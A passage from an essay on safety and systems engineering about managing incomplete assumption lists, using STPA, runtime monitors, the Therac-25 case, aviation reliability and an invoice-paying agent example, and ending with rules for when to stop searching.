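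The people who developed these methods don't claim to find every assumption about the world. Dewar and colleagues write that it is "clearly not possible to know when you have them all". In his later book, Dewar adds that planners can't hope to find every way a plan could fail. Leveson puts completeness first among the goals for her leading indicators, but concedes that "no process is perfect".

### Ways to manage without a complete list

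#### Assume the worst environment

STPA defines hazards by the worst-case environment, and engineers can design for that environment too. Leveson's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose sea wall was built for likely events. A worst-case analysis would also have covered water getting past the wall, and engineers could then have designed the plant to keep some power if that happened.

An analyst who doesn't know that invoices can be sold can still ask, "What if we pay the wrong party?" The company might then arrange a way to recover mistaken payments, which would help whatever caused the mistake.

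Taken literally, though, the approach makes most systems useless. If every supplier, employee and bank might be dishonest, the safest agent is one that pays nobody. Kang's *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems* argues that no practical system can withstand every deviation, and that it is unrealistic to expect a self-driving car to cope with a driver who is trying to crash into it. So somebody has to decide which bad behaviour is too extreme to plan for, and that decision is an assumption about people. The company's arrangement also depends on the assumption that banks and courts will help it get its money back.

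#### Restrict where the system operates

Engineers can also keep the system in surroundings that they understand. Kang suggests a monitor that checks the environment while the system runs. When it detects a deviation on the list of known ones, it triggers the response that engineers designed for that deviation. Any deviation not on the list triggers a more drastic response, such as an orderly shutdown.

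This is a good way to handle surprises if the monitor can detect them and stopping is safe, as it is for an accounts department that can pause for a day but not for an aircraft in flight. Detection is the harder problem, because a monitor can check only the events its designers chose to record. An invoice the supplier has sold can look identical to an unsold one, and the notice of sale may be in a letter the agent never reads.

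The company could restrict the environment by contract, forbidding suppliers to sell their invoices. That works only while the law enforces such clauses, and some countries have passed laws that override them. Restrictions also depend on the social assumption that nobody will widen the agent's use without repeating the analysis. A manager who sees the agent working well with 50 approved suppliers will want to try it with 5,000, just as other developers extended OAuth beyond websites.

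#### Let the list grow

In ABP, an important assumption stays on the list for the next round of planning unless events make it obsolete, so the list tends to grow. Dewar and colleagues think missing an assumption in one round matters much less than neglecting the most important ones already found.

Civil aviation is the best example of learning over time. Downer argues that calculations of a new airliner's reliability work in practice even though they can't work in principle. But he also argues that aviation's way of managing reliability is specific to that field, and compares it with nuclear energy. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft for decades, so an accident to one can teach engineers about all the others. An organization that runs a single unusual plant has no similar plants to learn from.

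A company that steadily finds missing assumptions may still never complete its list. Suppose its analysis is missing 100 assumptions, each yearly review finds half of those still missing, and changes in the world add ten new ones a year. The number missing before each review falls from 100 to 60, then to 40, and eventually settles at 20. From then on, each review finds ten and ten new ones arise before the next, so the list keeps growing but stays incomplete. If changes in the world add 40 a year, the number settles at 80.

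This approach therefore works only if the environment changes little between reviews, people report what goes wrong, and everybody can survive the first surprise.

#### Redesign so that fewer assumptions carry weight

Designers can sometimes make an assumption unimportant. Meira-Góes and colleagues modelled two radiation therapy machines, the Therac-20 and its successor, the Therac-25, which gave several patients fatal overdoses. Both models are safe if the nurse selects a beam, presses Enter, waits for the "beam ready" message and fires. But if the nurse selects the electron beam and then changes it to X-rays, the Therac-25 can fire before the part that flattens the X-ray beam has rotated into place.

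The Therac-20 has a hardware interlock that prevents this, so its safety doesn't depend on how nurses correct a mistake. The Therac-25 had no interlock because it seemed too expensive. The researchers changed the Therac-25 model so that the terminal ignores the keyboard until the part is in place, which made it as robust as the Therac-20. This is about as good a result as an engineer could want for the deviations that the model can express.

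A second safeguard is less reliable than it looks, because it helps only if it doesn't fail together with the first. Leveson cites the blowout preventer at the Deepwater Horizon well, whose redundant units could fail from a common cause. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues more generally that regulators' reasoning about redundancy leads to imperfect predictions.

The company could redesign its payments by asking each supplier, before every payment, who should receive the money. It would no longer have to know about finance firms or whatever replaces them, but it would need suppliers to answer honestly, even those that have already sold the invoice and could get paid twice by lying. The Therac case also depends on a social assumption, that whoever designs the next model will know why the interlock is there and be willing to pay for it.

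### When to stop looking

McCarthy described two things a program could do after conjecturing that it has all the relevant facts. It could carry out its plan at once, or it could be more cautious and look for further facts that might change the plan. A team of analysts has the same choice, and no calculation can make it for them. These rules would at least let them defend their decision to someone else:

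1. **Set the period and the permitted uses before starting.** Otherwise the search has no end.
2. **Finish what can be finished.** Fill in the templates. Where a critical component has a small, well-defined interface, compute its weakest assumption. Then spend the remaining time on events that the model has no words for.
3. **Change the source before stopping.** If three suppliers in a row mention nothing load-bearing, stop interviewing suppliers and try a bank, an auditor or somebody who investigates fraud. Stop when several different kinds of people have added nothing. Any number here is arbitrary, so the team should choose it in advance, before anyone is tired.
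4. **Search longer where the loss is permanent.** A late payment is easy to put right, so the company can afford to learn from it. For a death, the team should keep going until it can explain what would limit the harm if an assumption missing from the list failed. If nobody can explain this, a longer list probably won't help, and the design or its permitted uses should change.
5. **Don't let analysts shorten the list alone.** Dewar and colleagues say that 2,000 important assumptions are clearly too many, but they advise planners to err on the side of inclusion. Any cut should have the approval of the organization's leaders, who will have to live with the result. The team should also record what it cut and why.
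6. **Decide what will restart the search.** Obvious candidates are a new law, a new use, a new party between the system and the people it serves, and any incident that matches nothing on the list. For the invoice agent, one would be a letter asking the company to pay someone other than the supplier.
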